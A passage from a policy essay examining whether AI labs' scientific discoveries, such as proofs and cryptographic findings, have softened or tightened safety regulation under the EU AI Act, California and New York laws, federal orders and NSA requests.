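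When OpenAI proves a theorem first, the public loses nothing, but a mathematician may lose priority, a thesis topic or the point of several years' work. Mathematicians don't necessarily gain enough understanding from the proof to make up for that. Justin Solomon, an associate dean at MIT, said on the podcast *Odd Lots* that he had given up on the Navier–Stokes proof in its opening pages, according to 凤凰网. Releasing a huge batch of papers quickly impresses outsiders as a sign of ability, but it leaves specialists with more to check and less time to do it.

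A lab might accept this trade, since voters and customers vastly outnumber mathematicians, but most people learn what a theorem means from the mathematicians reporters call for comment. *Americans' confidence in scientists* (Kikuchi, 2026) found that most Americans trust scientists to act in the public's interest, though fewer do than before the pandemic. In Anthropic's survey, respondents trusted independent experts nearly three times as much as AI companies. Experts' influence has limits. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that trust in scientists differs by party, while opinion about AI does not. Still, a lab that alienates experts loses the people best able to vouch for it.

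Anthropic avoided that with its zeta function result, when James Maynard's praise in *Scientific American* reached readers who could not judge the proof themselves.

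## Do discoveries change how safety rules treat AI developers?

Discoveries could lead officials to regulate an AI lab more lightly in three ways. Legislators could exempt research from a law. Lobbyists could persuade them that strict rules would delay cures. Or a government could come to rely on a lab as a scientific partner and become reluctant to restrain it. Discoveries might also lead to stricter rules, since they show officials what a model can do.

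### What the EU AI Act exempts

The European Union's main AI law, the 2024 AI Act, exempts research in two ways. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any AI system or model before it goes on the market or into service, but not tests in real-world conditions. According to Recital 25, in the law's preamble, the exemptions are meant to respect freedom of science and avoid undermining research.

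Most cases under Article 2(6) depend on the word "sole." A model that a university builds to predict protein shapes, and that only researchers use, qualifies for the exemption, but a general-purpose model on public sale doesn't, because its developer also made it for writing, coding and conversation. Even if the general-purpose model proves a theorem, its developer still built it for those purposes too. The EU AI Act's preamble says that any other AI system used for research "should remain subject to" the law, so Claude isn't exempt when a chemist uses it only to look for drugs.

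Anthropic therefore has the same duties for Claude whether or not Claude has discovered anything. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must also test it for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

Article 2(8) is more useful to a lab. Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions* reproduces the definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes with an internal model. If it had run that model in Europe, it could have called the work a test of mathematical ability, which would probably have been exempt until the model went on sale.

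The exemption is less clear if a lab uses an unreleased model for months in its ordinary business, for example to write code for its products. The law counts supplying a system for a company's "own use" as putting it into service, which may end the exemption. But the preamble also excludes models used for purely internal processes, if the processes aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. The act may therefore apply least to the models behind the most impressive announcements, though the same would be true of an unreleased model that had discovered nothing.

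The timing also suggests that famous proofs did not lead to these exemptions. EU governments had agreed on a version of the scientific exemption by December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release and almost four years before the Navier–Stokes proof. Enthusiasm for AI in science may still have helped, since AlphaFold already existed.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has no general exemption for science. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and puts most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their assessments of such risks from internal use of their models. An unreleased model that proves theorems can therefore fall under SB 53 even where the EU law may not apply.

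New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 exempted accredited universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it spares | Systems built only for science; work before release | Release duties, when a lab shares a model mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate it | Universities doing academic research |
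| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Lighter duties for a commercial lab whose public model makes discoveries | None | None | None |

### The argument that rules delay cures

A lab that cannot get an exemption can still argue for a weaker law. The investor Marc Andreessen made the medical argument against slowing AI in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives".

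If a hypothetical medicine would save 50,000 lives a year, a month's delay would lead to about 4,200 deaths. A safety rule that caused the delay would still be worth having if it removed a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that would kill more than 4.2 million people. But a month spent testing a general-purpose model rarely delays a medicine by a month, because clinical trials take years and researchers can keep using the previous model. The argument that safety rules delay discoveries is strongest against rules that stop scientists from using a model at all.

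Opponents of California's SB 1047 made a broader version of this argument in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans, undergo audits and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, in a letter that it would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers out of the state. In *Fortune*, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that it would "cripple public sector and academic AI research". Li also had a commercial interest, as co-founder of a start-up backed by Andreessen's firm.

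The bill's text did change, but Anthropic's list of practical objections was the clearest influence. Wiener dropped a proposed new agency and limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. He said the amendments addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry". Another change protected people who spent less than $10 million adapting an existing model, which helped universities as well as start-ups.

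Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. He wrote that it risked "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good", which is close to the cures argument, though he didn't mention medicine. He mainly objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them. He then asked Li and other experts for advice, and their June 2025 report helped shape SB 53. Li influenced that law through her expertise as a scientist rather than through a lab's discovery.

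The next dispute was over whether Congress should override state laws. In March 2025 the labs sent the White House suggestions for a national AI plan. Google complained that policymakers had ignored the harm bad regulation could do to "innovation, national competitiveness, and scientific leadership". OpenAI asked for relief from "overly burdensome state laws", mainly so that American companies could stay ahead of China. Anthropic predicted that AI systems would match Nobel laureates in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027, and used the forecast to argue for more government testing.

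The White House's July 2025 plan promised new drugs and materials from AI and said that federal AI money should not go to states with burdensome AI rules. The labs' submissions included both ideas, but the plan didn't give the promised discoveries as the reason for withholding the money.

Congress was considering a stronger measure, a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz negotiated a version that cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on child safety and the use of people's voices and likenesses. Those changes addressed the concerns of parents and musicians, not scientists. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole measure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called it "far too blunt an instrument", although he expects AI to compress decades of medical progress into a few years.

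In December 2025 President Trump tried again with an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The order emphasized competition more than cures, saying that American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win a global race. The Leiden Declaration later asked governments to regulate AI and not to "believe the hype".

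### What the labs gave the Genesis Mission

AI developers could influence safety rules less visibly by partnering with the government than by lobbying. On 24 November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* notes that the industry had been expecting an order against state AI laws instead.

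The Department of Energy runs the Genesis Mission through its 17 national laboratories. In December it signed memorandums of understanding with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to PYMNTS's *24 Companies Join US Genesis Mission to Harness AI for Science*, Google DeepMind promised scientists at all 17 early access to its models, starting with AI co-scientist, a research assistant. OpenAI had already deployed its models in the laboratories. *US Energy Department signs AI collaboration deals with Big Tech* reports that Anthropic offered the laboratories Claude and a team of engineers to build agents for them.

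The government can offer AI labs several benefits in return. *White House Orders AI for Science* reports that researchers will work with the companies to train models on federal datasets that outsiders cannot normally use. A lab also gains a prestigious customer and a chance to make discoveries with government equipment.

The agreements don't appear to have eased the rules for any lab. The order against state laws came a week before the memorandums and applied to every developer, including Meta, which had not signed one. PYMNTS described Genesis in the context of an administration that already favoured light regulation, so the companies had little to gain by signing.

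Anthropic's experience suggests that partnership gives weak protection. In February 2026, two months after the company signed its partnership agreement, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology because it would not drop its limits on military uses of Claude. Its scientific usefulness did not prevent the order, which a federal judge blocked in March.

A government is also dependent only if it has no good alternative. The Department of Energy says in *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* that anything built for the mission must be "architecture-agnostic", meaning not tied to one supplier's technology. At least three leading AI labs offer similar models, so the department could replace one of them. This could change if a laboratory spent years building its experiments around one company's agents.

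### The request to pause code-breaking research

The clearest government reaction to a discovery so far was an attempt to slow the work. The *New York Times* reported on 3 December 2026 that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it. The request had come weeks earlier, before rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

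In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The labs had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether every lab paused.

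Barrett (2026) reported on 8 December, in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, that the NSA disputes these accounts. The evidence for the request therefore comes from unnamed sources, though two news organizations reported it separately.

OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the discoveries in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. They said that, while testing unreleased models, each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies consulted the government about "what to disclose and when" and restricted access to the findings, but they didn't announce a pause.

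OpenAI and Anthropic also withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't tell which lab was first and neither can claim priority. The two labs had fought over credit in September, but this time they issued a single statement. Labs can evidently stop competing for credit, or at least postpone it, when a finding is dangerous enough.

As a defensive measure, the NSA also called on 2 December for an immediate move to post-quantum encryption. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that eight technology companies backed the call. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

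Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She does support careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, and wants labs, security agencies and cryptographers to coordinate. But people trust a cipher because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. She argues that stopping legitimate researchers leaves adversaries free to make the same discovery, and that nobody can assume mathematics will stay inside one country or a few companies.

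Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so a pause could harm her business, but she disclosed this and her argument doesn't depend on it. The argument works better against the fear that a rival will find a weakness independently than against the fear that a spy will steal one, because a lab that finds an attack creates a file worth stealing. Early warning helps only if defenders can replace the weak systems before an attacker gets the method, and it cannot protect messages that somebody recorded years ago and will decrypt later. These limits favour continuing the research under tight security, roughly as the joint statement describes.

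### Models that labs hold back

Labs also restrict models themselves when scientific skill overlaps with dangerous skill. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organizations that would use it to secure their software. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of trend, but that it was unclear how much better it was at finding them in practice.

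In July a researcher working with the restricted model discovered an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the attack cost about $100,000 and effectively halved HAWK's key strength. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Anthropic could publish the method because nobody had deployed HAWK, but it kept December's findings private because people already rely on the affected systems.

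Anthropic has since released versions of the same model to the public. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, are one model, but Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations in those fields can apply for Mythos. OpenAI took a similar step with GPT-6 Astra, which it judged to have reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company planned to give trusted testers first access to its strongest hacking abilities.

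These are company decisions, not legal ones, and the models' hacking ability prompted them more than any theorem did. But the biology safeguards directly affect the argument about cures. A model that can help design a medicine may also help someone design a pathogen, so the ability a lab advertises to hospitals is also the reason its safety staff restrict the model. Letting researchers apply for access can reduce the harm to medicine, as long as small laboratories can get approved as easily as large drug companies.

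### Proofs as warnings

Officials can also learn from an unreleased model's proof that the lab has something stronger than the products they have seen. OpenAI presented its Navier–Stokes result partly in this way. The company wrote in its September post that it was important to tell the world about the pace of progress, and that the internal model was "significantly more capable" than Astra. In a thread the same day, OpenAI (2026) said that keeping AI steerable and accountable "may require more deliberate choices about the pace of progress".

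According to Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for an industry slowdown two days earlier. Altman backed "pacing" the following week, Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported. On 30 November, ten days after the Riemann announcement, Amodei proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a new model to develop the next one. He also wanted the government to be able to block training or releases, according to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026).

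These requests would be odd if the labs were using discoveries to win lighter treatment. A sceptic could reply that leading companies can afford to follow rules that smaller rivals cannot. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the proposals of five large developers and notes that some competitors had objected. A company can also sound responsible by asking for a law it doesn't expect to pass.

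A week after the Navier–Stokes proof, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump and Congress were not rushing to act. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord, a one-page voluntary agreement that calls for outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the agreement as Washington's response to a run of safety failures, not to the mathematics.

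The accord also allows a rough comparison, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it on the same terms as Meta and xAI, which were not known for famous discoveries.

### What would show that a discovery changed a rule

The strongest evidence that discoveries soften safety rules would be dated drafts showing that a law became less strict after a lab cited a discovery, along with a letter, meeting note or statement from a legislator that gave the discovery as the reason. Researchers could also compare regulators' wording with the companies' submissions, as Bertrand and colleagues did for corporate grants. The case would be stronger still if labs with discoveries were treated better than similar labs without them, and if the difference appeared only after the discoveries.

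None of the bills and orders from 2024 and 2025 meets this standard. The labs' submissions and the official texts share some phrases, but governments praised AI science before the famous theorems and made the traceable changes to address other concerns. The theorems are also too recent to have influenced laws passed in 2025.

Seeing a company make the cures argument and then seeing a weaker law is poor evidence, because legislators weaken most bills before they pass. Suppose they weaken 80 percent of AI bills when the argument has no effect and 90 percent when it does. Someone who thought there was a 20 percent chance that the argument worked, and then saw one bill weakened, should raise that estimate only to

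(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 22 percent.

The evidence that discoveries bring scrutiny is stronger, because the joint statement confirms that the labs reported their findings and then consulted the government about disclosure. But officials were reacting to a threat to encryption and would have worried just as much if a lab without prestige had found it. The episode therefore shows the effect of dangerous knowledge but is little evidence about the effect of prestige.

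Some of the relevant decisions may never appear in a public document. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. Outsiders would have no drafts to compare and no list of failed models to show whether a lab's scientific standing had helped a model pass such a review, or whether a discovery had delayed one.
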